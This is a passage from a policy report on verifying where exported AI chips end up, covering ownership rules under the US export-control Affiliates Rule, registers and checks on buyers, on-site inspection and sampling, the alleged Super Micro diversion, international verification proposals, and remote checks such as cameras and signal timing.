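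In the last row, Alder holds just under half of Cedar, so none of Cedar's stake counts, leaving only Alder's direct 30%. A company that wanted to stay outside the rule would arrange its holdings this way.

A small change in ownership can also push a company over the threshold. If Merbau has 10,000 shares and Cedar owns 4,900 of them, Merbau becomes restricted if Cedar buys 100 more of them. Merbau also becomes restricted if it instead buys back and cancels 200 of the founders' shares, because Cedar then holds 4,900 out of 9,800, which is exactly half. A seller that rechecked its customer only when a listed party bought shares would miss the change caused by the buyback.

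### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

Before BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect on 29 September 2025, listed companies could set up new subsidiaries faster than BIS could list them by name. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) counted over 3,000 parties named on the two BIS lists and estimated that the rule had probably raised the number covered to well into the tens of thousands. The government's combined search tool, the Consolidated Screening List, would no longer contain every restricted company.

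The rule also gave sellers a stronger reason to check who owns their customers. Liability is strict, so a company that ships to a covered customer breaks the rule even if it knew nothing about the owner, although BIS takes that ignorance into account when it sets the penalty. A seller that knows a listed party has a stake in a customer, but not how large the stake is, must find out or apply for a licence, unless an exception applies. BIS conceded that ownership data are hard to get in some countries, but it forecast only 245 extra licence applications a year, which suggests that it expected most sellers to drop affected customers rather than apply.

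The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused it on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its new export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the pause to 10 January 2027, the day the truce now expires. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS left the text of the rule unchanged, so it will return in January unless BIS acts again. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* predicts that the rule will remain a bargaining chip and warns that it could be suspended again or return at short notice.

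The pause matters less for AI chips than it might seem, because the headquarters test still covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The main gap is listed owners based outside China, like the Swiss company in the table.

Neither test would have stopped Aivres, the American subsidiary of the blacklisted company Inspur, from buying chips in the United States. The Affiliates Rule excludes US companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party, and the headquarters requirement applies only to chips going abroad. Aivres would still need any licence required for its own exports, but as the exporter it would also be responsible for checking the customer.

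### Whether the takeover itself needs permission

A licence requirement applies to an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. After Merbau's founders sell their shares, the next shipment of chips to Merbau would clearly need a licence. It is less clear whether the sale counts as a transfer of the chips Merbau already has, because the same company still holds them.

The November 2026 rule that restricts Chinese companies' access to more than 12 million TPP may change this for larger fleets. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a later change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as an in-country transfer, and that the duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware. Merbau's original 1,000 H100s have about 15.8 million TPP. If a Chinese parent bought the firm while Merbau was still using all of them itself, BIS could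 argue that the takeover created a prohibited use. The 440 chips left after Merbau's earlier shipments and sales have about 7 million TPP, which is below the limit. WilmerHale also doubts whether Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of the rule, so a court may have to decide.

This uncertainty limits what any monitoring can achieve. A seller that discovers a takeover can refuse new orders, withhold repairs and tell BIS, but it has no general power to take the chips back.

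### Asking the buyer to report changes

The easiest way to find out who owns a company is to ask the company. A sales contract can require the buyer to report a change of owner, and can let the seller cancel undelivered orders if the owner changes. National Law Review advises exporters to review their customer and distributor contracts for such clauses before January. BIS's 2025 guidance on chip diversion recommends a signed and dated certificate that gives the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, but its list of what the certificate should contain does not include a promise to report a later change.

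Many contracts define a change of control as the sale of a majority, which would miss Alder's and Birch's 25% stakes and the increase in Cedar's stake from 49% to 50%. A better clause would cover every holding above a low threshold such as 10%, any change in the parent's headquarters, any right to appoint directors, and any claim a lender has over the chips or the shares.

Even a well-written clause works only if the buyer is honest and knows when its ownership changes. Merbau may not know that an investor two levels above it has sold its stake. The seller also has less leverage once it has delivered the chips and been paid, unless the buyer wants repairs or more hardware. And the contract binds only the two firms that signed it, so the chip designer might not hear about the takeover even if a reseller in Kuala Lumpur does.

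A government can demand notice before control passes. US manufacturers and exporters of military goods must register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). According to DDTC (2024), a registrant must give at least 60 days' notice before a foreign person acquires it, and must report certain changes within five days of completion. The rule, as published on FindLaw, covers transfers of "ownership or control", so the parties can't avoid it by limiting the sale to 49%. Foreign-owned registrants must also identify the people who ultimately own or control them.

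Sixty days' notice gives officials time to ask questions while the old owners are still in charge. The arrangement works because the registrant is in the United States and needs the government's approval to stay in business. Neither is true of a chip buyer in Johor, but BIS now requires a licence for most sales to Malaysia. It could make advance notice of a takeover a condition of the licence and refuse further chips to a company that broke it. This would not help with chips that arrived before November 2026, such as Merbau's, or with buyers that never intend to ask for more.

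### Looking the buyer up again

A seller that does not want to rely on the buyer can search company records regularly. A Malaysian company must report a change of shareholders to the national registry within 14 days. If a data vendor copies the registry once a month and the seller screens its customers once a week, the seller could learn about the sale of Merbau as much as seven weeks later. The hardware could be trucked away well before then, but the seller would still find out much sooner than if it waited for Merbau's next order.

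The search would return only the name of a Singapore holding company. The seller would then have to look up that company's shareholders in Singapore, find the Shenzhen firm among them and establish where it has its headquarters. Ordinary shareholder lists are enough in this simple case. They would fail if the Shenzhen firm had paid a Singaporean to hold the shares in their own name under a private agreement, because every filing would then show a local owner.

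Commercial databases trace a buyer's chain of owners automatically. Avellar and Grunewald name SolidIntel, AEB and WireScreen as examples of platforms that combine corporate filings with restricted-party lists. They see incomplete or outdated records as the main weakness, because a platform that relies on them may miss an owner hidden behind a complicated structure. They suggest that BIS might eventually have to accredit the platforms.

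Vendors of ownership data can sometimes find links that ownership percentages don't show. One vendor, Kharon, found that Avery, a person on the Entity List, had transferred several companies to associates and relatives before and after being listed, one of them shortly after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. A search for current shareholders would have cleared those companies. Kharon found the link by comparing old records with new ones, so a monitoring system should keep its old results. However, vendors have a commercial interest in publicizing such cases, and a transfer to a relative can be genuine.

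### How good the ownership registers are

Shareholder lists show the legal owner. Many countries also keep beneficial-ownership registers, which are supposed to name the people behind that owner. The table covers the three such systems in Merbau's new chain of ownership and three others for comparison.

| Place | Who must appear | Deadline for reporting a change |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Anyone with 20% or more, or with control | 14 days after the company records it |
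| Singapore | Anyone with more than 25%, or with control | 2 business days after the company updates its own register |
| China | Anyone with 25% or more, or with control | 30 days |
| United Kingdom | Anyone with more than 25%, or with significant control | 14 days |
| European Union, from July 2027 | Anyone with 25% or more, or with control | 28 days |
| United States, since March 2025 | Owners of foreign companies registered in a US state, with 25% or substantial control | 30 days |

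A system that met these deadlines would be current enough for most purposes. But in several places the period starts only when the company learns of a change or records it, so a company that doesn't ask its shareholders can have outdated ownership information without missing a deadline. Exporters also can't read most of these registers, because many governments restrict access to owners' personal data.

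The thresholds fit the US tests badly. In the example where Alder and Birch each own exactly 25%, a register with a limit of "more than 25%" would list no one for either stake on the basis of ownership alone. Five listed parties with 10% each would not appear in the registers of any of the six places, although together they would own half the company. The registers also record people, whereas the Entity List mostly names companies and institutions. A state-owned company may have no individual owner to report. An owner's name and nationality are of limited use for the headquarters test, because a company can be run from a country other than its owner's, as when a Singaporean owns a company run from Shenzhen.

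Registries have traditionally accepted what companies file. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness searched the UK register, which was then open to the public and largely unchecked, and found more than 4,000 listed beneficial owners under two years old, including one who had not yet been born. Most of these were presumably typing errors, but the register had accepted them. A search for impossible entries also can't show how many plausible entries are false.

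In 2023, researchers from the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick examined a separate UK register of overseas companies that own British property. For 71% of the properties held through foreign shell companies, essential information about the owners was missing or not publicly accessible. The rules allowed some of these gaps, for instance where a trust held the shares. Neither study measured how long a correct entry stays correct, which someone monitoring chip buyers would most want to know.

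Since November 2025, the UK has been phasing in a requirement that company directors and beneficial owners prove their identity. This should remove entries for people who have not been born, but it does not prove that a real person is the true owner, so a paid nominee with a valid passport would pass.

European Union countries already have to keep central registers of people who own more than 25% of a company or control it by other means. A 2024 regulation will replace the varying national rules on 10 July 2027. Companies will have to check their information at least once a year, and banks and other regulated firms that notice a discrepancy will have to report it within 14 days. A companion directive lets registry staff inspect company premises. Unlike the US rules, the regulation multiplies shares along a chain of companies, but it also applies a separate control test. Someone with 60% of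 a holding company that owns 50% of a data centre firm would therefore count as an owner of the firm both because they indirectly hold 30% of it and because they control the holding company. On paper, this will be the most thorough of the six systems, but it has no track record yet.

Under a 2021 US law, most small companies were to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and to update the report within 30 days of a change. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to file, and they may leave out American owners.

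The exemption weakened checks on domestic shell companies, which can buy chips in the United States without an export licence and ship them abroad later. It probably made little difference to a company like Aivres, which exported billions of dollars' worth of equipment, because the original rules already excused firms with more than 20 full-time US employees, a US office and over $5 million in US sales.

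### Whether enhanced KYC can become monitoring

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that know-your-customer checks cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. This applies even to a fairly demanding, enhanced version of the checks. For sales that BIS defined as high-risk, the seller would collect the customer's registration number, subsidiaries, beneficial owners and shareholding percentages, and the names of directors and major shareholders. The seller would screen them against five US lists, then file a form with BIS confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any warning signs.

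The conclusion is correct about that procedure. The form records what the seller knew on one day, and the procedure does not require the seller to check again.

That claim is too strong as a description of the method. Once a seller has a customer's company number and list of owners in a database, it can repeat the screening every night and then only has to investigate the matches. Sellers already have a reason to do part of this, because the government adds names to its lists throughout the year. Avellar and Grunewald's own audit proposal would also repeat some checks. It would require a report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips within 12 months, and BIS's computers would compare those reports with shipment records. Regular buyers would therefore be checked repeatedly, but a company that bought once and stopped would not.

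The November rule pushes sellers in the same direction. The National Law Review explains that an exporter must tell the recipient that switching to a restricted use later requires permission, and that BIS expects the exporter to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers' ownership and control. According to WilmerHale, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. The exporter therefore has a strong reason to ask for this information, but mainly when it has another shipment to make.

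The main obstacle is still that no one has a clear duty to check for ownership changes between shipments. BIS could close this gap through licence conditions. For example, it could require the seller to rescreen each buyer every quarter while the chips remain controlled, and the buyer to confirm its owners once a year.

For Merbau, quarterly screening would probably reveal an openly recorded sale to the Singapore company, and that company's Shenzhen parent, within about five months. This allows 14 days for the filing, a month for the vendor and three months for the seller. Screening would not reveal a nominee or an unpublished agreement about board seats, or help with Merbau's other three changes, which do not affect who owns it.

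## Inspecting data centres on site

Company records can show that Merbau Cloud has a new owner, but someone has to visit Johor to confirm that its servers are still there. BIS does this through end-use checks, which are government visits or inquiries, before or after shipment, to confirm that the declared user has the goods and is using them as declared. Chip designers and server builders also visit some of their customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding accredited auditors, who are private inspectors approved by the government, though no such scheme exists yet for AI chips.

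They rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but so costly and intrusive that they would reserve it for high-risk exports. It is only that effective if the inspector tests the machines, because an inspector who just reads the labels may record an inventory that is complete but false.

### Before the visit

The inspector first chooses a site. A large delivery, a new owner or a sudden fall in power use can be a reason to visit, and the inspector can pick further sites at random.

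The company then sends the documents that Avellar and Grunewald list: the export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also sends the names and credentials of the people who will accompany the inspectors.

An inspector needs to check the company's inventory against a second list from somebody else, such as the reseller's invoices, export filings or a chip registry. If Merbau leaves the chips it shipped to Hong Kong off its inventory, an inspector who works only from that inventory will find every chip listed and won't notice that others are missing. Even a rough figure helps. If exporters have sent thousands of chips to a building that could hold only a few hundred, the inspector has grounds to investigate without reading any serial numbers.

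The Taiwanese smuggling case over 130 B300 servers shows why the building's capacity matters. In September 2025, staff from the Taiwan offices of Nvidia and Super Micro visited the data centre where the buyer said it would install the servers. Prosecutors allege that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office knew the buyer was passing off a price quotation as a lease, and hid that the space was too small for all 130. Nvidia's checkers did not know this and believed the arrangement was in order, according to UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*, a Taiwanese news report. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling, which a visitor could have compared with the power in the contract. A project manager at the data centre denies any crime and says his company was only the landlord. Nvidia says it found no sign that its employees knew of the diversion.

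### In the hall

At the door, the inspectors compare the hosts' credentials with those the company sent. They then count the racks and servers. Merbau's hall should hold 125 servers, so they will count only 85 after 40 have left for Hong Kong. Looking for listed machines on the floor finds missing chips. To find chips that nobody declared, the inspectors should also look into storerooms and pick some machines from the floor to look up on the list.

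The inspectors next draw a random sample of serial numbers and find each chip, because a count cannot show whether the servers are the right ones. They can either use the label on a server to look up the chips inside it or open the server. They also look for signs that somebody has replaced a label.

Stickers are easy to copy, so inspectors have to confirm that the machines run. They can have a server list its chips on screen and then run a standard calculation. Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the H100's speed at the precision commonly used for training, so the time taken would reveal A100s in a server labelled as containing H100s. The test interrupts whoever is renting the server, which is one reason to test only a sample.

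A dishonest host could still falsify what appears on the screen. Attestation, a cryptographic proof that a running chip is a particular genuine device, is harder to fake. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key it has held since manufacture, and the inspector checks the signature against the designer's certificate. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer would fail.

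A dummy could forward the number to the real chip in another country and pass back the answer. Inspectors in the room can make this much harder by unplugging the server's network cables before the test. They have less protection against someone who has extracted the key, because a stolen key would defeat the test even with inspectors present. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider protecting the key the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

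Because attestation takes longer than reading a label, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first and then use attestation to confirm. Inspectors would then have to run attestation on some chips whose labels match, since a good forgery would pass the first check.

Inspectors photograph the equipment they have checked, recording the time and place, and save copies of the matching inventory records. Their report lists the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the company's explanations, and recommends next steps. Avellar and Grunewald propose keeping these reports in a BIS database, where officials could consult them before a follow-up visit or a licence renewal.

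Inspectors should set a deadline for locating any missing chip. If Merbau says that a server is at a repair depot, the inspector can ask for the depot's receipt and have the depot attest the chips. If nobody can produce the server by the deadline, the inspector should refer the case to investigators.

### How many chips to check

Large sites have too many chips to test them all, but a fairly small random sample can find a large loss. Suppose a share d of the listed chips is missing. One random check then has a probability of 1 − d of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that n checks all do so is (1 − d)^n, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

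1 − (1 − d)^n

For 95% confidence, (1 − d)^n must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d)

If 5% of the chips are missing, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the inspector needs 59 checks. For small losses, three divided by d is a good approximation.

| Share of listed chips missing | Checks for 95% confidence, by the formula | Exact number at a 1,000-chip site | Chips missing at a 100,000-chip site |
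|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 57 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 258 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 | 100 |

The formula treats the site as very large. At a small site, each check noticeably shortens the list of chips left to check, so the inspector needs fewer checks than the formula gives. If only one chip out of 1,000 is gone, the inspector has to check 950 to have a 95% chance of discovering that it is missing.

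The required sample depends on the share of chips missing, so the same number of missing chips is harder to detect at a large operator. Merbau's 320 chips in Hong Kong are 32% of its fleet, and eight random checks would probably reveal that some are missing. At a 100,000-chip site, 320 chips would be 0.32% of the total, and an inspector would need about 930 checks for the same chance of detection. At five minutes each, those checks would take nearly ten working days.

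If an inspector makes 299 checks and finds every chip, the checks would probably have revealed a loss of 1% or more, but smaller losses remain quite possible.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the list is accurate. Each diverted chip the company leaves off lowers d, and if it leaves them all off, d is zero and no sample is large enough to detect the diversion.

The choice also has to be random, and the inspector should make it after arriving. If the host is allowed to declare a tenth of the racks off limits because a customer is using them, all the missing chips could be from that tenth.

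Reading every chip in a few servers is convenient, but it also weakens the sample, because smugglers usually take whole servers. An inspector who reads all eight chips in each of eight servers gets 64 serial numbers, more than the 59 in the table, but has effectively made only eight checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, eight checks have a 34% chance of finding a missing one. The 59 checks must cover 59 servers, or 59 chips drawn individually from the whole list.

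Finally, the formula assumes that a check fails whenever the real chip has gone. If a substitute is in its place, the inspector may not notice. Let p be the probability that a check exposes a substitute. The chance of finding at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − dp)^n

If 5% of the chips have been replaced, the inspector needs 119 checks with a test that exposes half of the substitutes, or 598 with a test that exposes a tenth of them. If the labels are perfect copies and the inspector reads only labels, p is zero and checking every server would find no substitutes. The figures of 119 and 598 are optimistic because they treat each check as a separate chance. If all the substitutes come from the same workshop, a test that misses one will probably miss the rest.

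### The Super Micro indictment

US prosecutors allege that smugglers have already used substitutes on a large scale. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

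Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock that August. According to the indictment, the defendants had by then set up thousands of non-working dummy servers where the buyer was supposed to store its purchases. Some of these dummies, with new labels, allegedly reappeared at a warehouse for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. The indictment dates the warehouse setup to December 2025 and accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm, so they want inspectors to check the hosts' credentials.

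Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October, so the allegations against both remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Prosecutors have asked Nvidia, as a witness, for information about the diversion of Super Micro products, according to *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* (The Straits Times, early December).

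If the allegations are true, nearly all the servers in the warehouse may have been dummies. In that case, a better test would have helped inspectors far more than a larger sample, because switching on one server chosen at random would almost certainly have exposed the scheme, even though reading 2,995 stickers might have revealed nothing wrong.

Keeping the servers in a warehouse helped the alleged scheme, because nobody expects a boxed server to be running. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than many warehouses could easily supply, so inspectors could instead seal a few randomly chosen boxes and follow them to a data centre that can power them. A buyer that keeps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing chips in storage should also have to explain why.

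In both the US and the Taiwanese cases, prosecutors accuse someone who worked for a company doing the checking. Liaw sat on Super Micro's board while its compliance team audited the buyer, and the manager accused in Taiwan worked for Nvidia. A seller's sales staff have a reason to want an inspection to go well, so they should not choose the date or learn which machines the inspectors will test.

### What possession leaves open

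A thorough visit can establish that particular working chips were in the building that day. It would expose only one of Merbau's four changes, the shipment to Hong Kong.

The resale, the takeover and the new rental customer all leave the hardware in place. Inspectors can ask for invoices, leases and billing records, but then they are relying on documents again. Staff may know more about who rents the servers, so inspectors should ask them while on site.

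The result also begins to age as soon as the inspectors leave. Merbau could load the servers onto a lorry that evening.

### How much notice to give

Announced visits are easier for everyone because the company can collect its papers, bring in staff who have the keys, and free some servers for testing. But it can also use the time to borrow machines from another site or prepare dummy ones. The Justice Department says that the relabelling in the Super Micro case took place before the Commerce inspection, which would have been impossible if the defendants had not known that inspectors were coming.

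A surprise visit removes most of that time, but the inspectors may find nobody who can open the racks. They also generally need the host country's consent, and asking for it can alert the company. Avellar and Grunewald would allow both kinds of visit and choose between them based on the site's risk and compliance record.

A useful compromise is for inspectors to announce the visit in advance but name the serial numbers they want to see only once they are in the data hall. This works well against a company that has only a few real servers to show, but badly if the company has time to fetch all its servers from elsewhere. Two sister companies could also show the same servers on different days under different labels. Attestation would catch them, because relabelling a chip does not change its key.

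An international agreement can let one government demand a challenge visit to a site in another country, even a site that the other government never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members this right since 1997, but none used it in the first 25 years. A government that requests a challenge visit is publicly accusing another, may reveal how it learned about the site, and looks foolish if inspectors find an ordinary warehouse. The right may still deter violations, but inspectors can't rely on it for routine work.

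### Visits by risk and visits by lot

Inspectors can visit only some of the sites each year. Suppose chips have gone missing from five of 100 sites, and an agency can visit ten. If it picks the ten at random, it has a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the five, and on average it will visit 0.5 of them.

Now suppose the agency scores sites by risk, and its 20 most suspicious sites include four of the five. Ten visits within that group will reach two of those four on average, four times as many. Selection by risk is clearly better for catching smugglers.

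But it never reaches the fifth site, and an operator that learns how the scoring works can stay out of the suspicious group. If the agency moved two of its ten visits to the 80 sites outside that group, it would have a one-in-forty chance of finding the fifth site but would reach, on average, 0.4 fewer of the other four.

That makes random visits a poor way to catch smugglers this year, but they can measure how common diversion is. The agency cannot learn this from visits to suspicious sites alone, because those sites are not typical. The sampling formula works for sites as well as for chips. If inspectors visited 59 sites chosen at random from a long list and found nothing wrong, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the sites on the list had a problem that their tests could detect. Current estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on a guess about how much of it is detected,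 so making a small share of visits random every year would be worth catching fewer smugglers.

### Iraq before 1991

Neither method can select a site that is not on the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, learned this in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and confirmed that the material Iraq had declared was there. Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at undeclared sites. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the war and the UN Security Council had given them much wider access.

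Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the IAEA's mechanical focus on individual facilities. More careful counting at the declared buildings would not have helped, because the declared material was in place. Chip sampling would also miss undeclared sites, because d in the sampling formula is the share of *listed* chips that are missing. A government that reports ten data centres and hides an eleventh can have a d of zero at all ten.

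The IAEA later adopted a "state-level approach", in which it uses everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide where and how to inspect. For chips, the corresponding evidence would include factory output, customs data, electricity use and inspection reports.

Chip inspectors have an advantage over the IAEA because almost no country can make its own advanced AI chips, whereas Iraq developed its own equipment for enriching uranium. If inspectors know how many chips the few manufacturers have shipped, they can subtract those found at declared sites to see how many are unaccounted for, though they would still have to find them.

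### Inspections under an international agreement

Proposals for agreements on AI mostly start from this advantage. Scher and Thiergart would first locate chips at the factories or through governments' own reports, which inspectors would check. The inspectors would then count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, so it could start as soon as governments agreed to let inspectors in. But it works only if the parties can stop chips from being smuggled before inspectors count them.

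Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. They warn that inspectors may still have to monitor fairly small data centres, such as those with about 5,000 chips, because developers can link several sites for one training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that the declared uses of large amounts of AI compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether at known data centres or hidden ones. Weapons inspectors in Iraq had similar tasks. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

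Inspectors could start soonest with the sources that depend on people, while the technical ones still need research before they could withstand a determined government. Nobody knows how many insiders would talk, or how well the others would lie. But hiding chips involves many people. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly needed brokers, executives at the buyer and a shipping company, and surveillance cameras filmed two men preparing the dummies. An inspector could have learned more from any of these people than from the stickers.

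*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The coalition would look for existing chips using supply chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

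Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so the limit is strict. At 40% of their rated speed, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Merbau's original 1,000 chips, split into 63 lots of no more than 16, could together reach 10^24 in a month, or somewhat longer given the slow links between lots. Inspectors could not search every office with room for two servers, so they would have to choose sites based on tips and intelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

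Counting chips also cannot show whether a model trained on them is dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose separate audits of the models and of their developers' security and management. National AI safety institutes would oversee these audits and could pause a model's development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

A government with something to hide may keep inspectors out. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that the other parties could presume that the government had also broken the substantive rules. They could then act on a refusal without having to prove what was inside the building.

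## Checking from a distance between visits

An inspection shows where Merbau Cloud's servers were on one day. If inspectors return once a year, the company could move the servers and go unnoticed for up to twelve months. Cameras, video calls, requests to send in particular chips, and timed signals can shorten that gap without an inspector having to fly to Johor.

### Fixed cameras

The inspector starts with the same inventory and rack map as for a visit, then installs cameras in the hall. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on another's footage. Each camera would carry a cryptographic certificate proving which device the video came from. The camera would also stamp the video with the time and place, and send it over an encrypted link that the inspector controls.

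Cameras provide a continuous record of whether the racks have stayed in place. One at the loading dock would have filmed Merbau's 40 servers leaving for the warehouse. Weapons inspectors have used cameras this way for decades. The IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. The IAEA's cameras are not for sale, however. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable certificates, but could not confirm that it stamps its footage with the time and place.

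A camera films only the outside of a server, so its footage might not show that someone had removed the chips and left the case. An operator could also replace the live feed with AI-generated video of a hall full of servers. Inspectors can make the feed harder to fake by asking staff at random moments to do something unscripted on camera. They can also add laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items. A forger would then have to fake matching data from both the cameras and the scanners.

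### Video walkthroughs

Where permanent cameras are not feasible, an auditor can direct a walkthrough by video call. The company sends its documents in advance. During the call, an employee films the building's exterior, the server rooms, the rack labels and the dashboards that list the chips. The auditor chooses the route as they go, asks the employee to open particular servers, and reads serial numbers from a random sample. To prove that the video is live, the employee holds up a code that the auditor has just supplied. The auditor then compares the footage with the export and inventory records.

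A video call produces much the same evidence as a visit that checks only labels, and fake labels can defeat both. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case had stickers that would have looked as convincing on screen as in person. The auditor can ask for cryptographic attestation during the call, but nobody is there on the auditor's behalf to unplug the network cables first. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as moderately effective. That seems fair for a follow-up to an earlier visit, but generous for a site that no inspector has entered.

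### Asking for a chip back

An inspector can also ask the holder to send in a chip. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a chip registry and give each holder 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office by established courier. Staff there would compare the chip with the records and return it. A late parcel, a missing chip or signs of tampering would prompt an investigation.

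The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from a data centre in China in time, though this is easier when the two countries are a few hours apart by air. The method also needs a registry to draw from, and none exists. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a relabelled chip or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

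Avellar and Grunewald argue that operators would hardly be disturbed by the random requests, which would add only a small fraction to the routine work of replacing failed chips. In a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, operators physically replaced about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s each year, or roughly five chips.

That conclusion depends on how many chips BIS asks for. Detecting a 5% loss at a 1,000-chip site takes 57 random checks. If BIS used return requests for all of them, the site would remove almost 13 times the four or five chips it normally replaces in a year. Sampling across a whole country would be much less of a burden. For 100,000 chips, 299 requests would be enough to detect a 1% loss, compared with about 450 ordinary replacements a year. If BIS limited itself to a tenth of the ordinary replacements, or 45 requests, it could reliably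 detect only a loss of more than 6%.

A requested chip also differs from a failed one because it is still earning money when it is removed. Suppose each of the 57 chips is away for a week. If the other seven chips in its server keep running, the site loses about 0.1% of its annual computing time. If the whole server has to stand idle, the loss is about 0.9%. BIS could avoid most of this by lending replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. The disruption would therefore probably be small, but the measured replacement rate is poor evidence for that. The rate also comes from a single American centre, whose staff may handle chips more or less carefully than a commercial operator's.

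### Timing a signal

A much cheaper test measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, asks the chip for the same signed reply an inspector would request for on-site attestation, and times the reply.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. The chip therefore cannot be further away than:

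distance ≤ 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. Some links, such as radio, are faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, and draw a circle with a radius of 750 km.

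Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, a short distance from Merbau's hall in Johor. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a message from Singapore would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back by fibre. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of Singapore, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, but it could still be in Kuala Lumpur or parts of Sumatra. A reply to a second landmark would place the chip within a second circle, and the chip would have to be where the two circles overlap.

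A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the landmark, which includes both Johor and Hong Kong. A slow reply can't by itself prove that the chip is far away, because a congested line or an operator who deliberately holds back the reply can also cause the delay. A fast reply does prove that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. Officials therefore can't use a slow reply to a message from Shanghai to show that a chip is outside China. They need a fast reply to a message from a landmark outside China.

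Timing a chip's replies works best when the chip is far from the border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply in well under 2 milliseconds for inspectors to rule out that it is across the border. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries. Inspectors should also send several messages and use the fastest reply, because congestion can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

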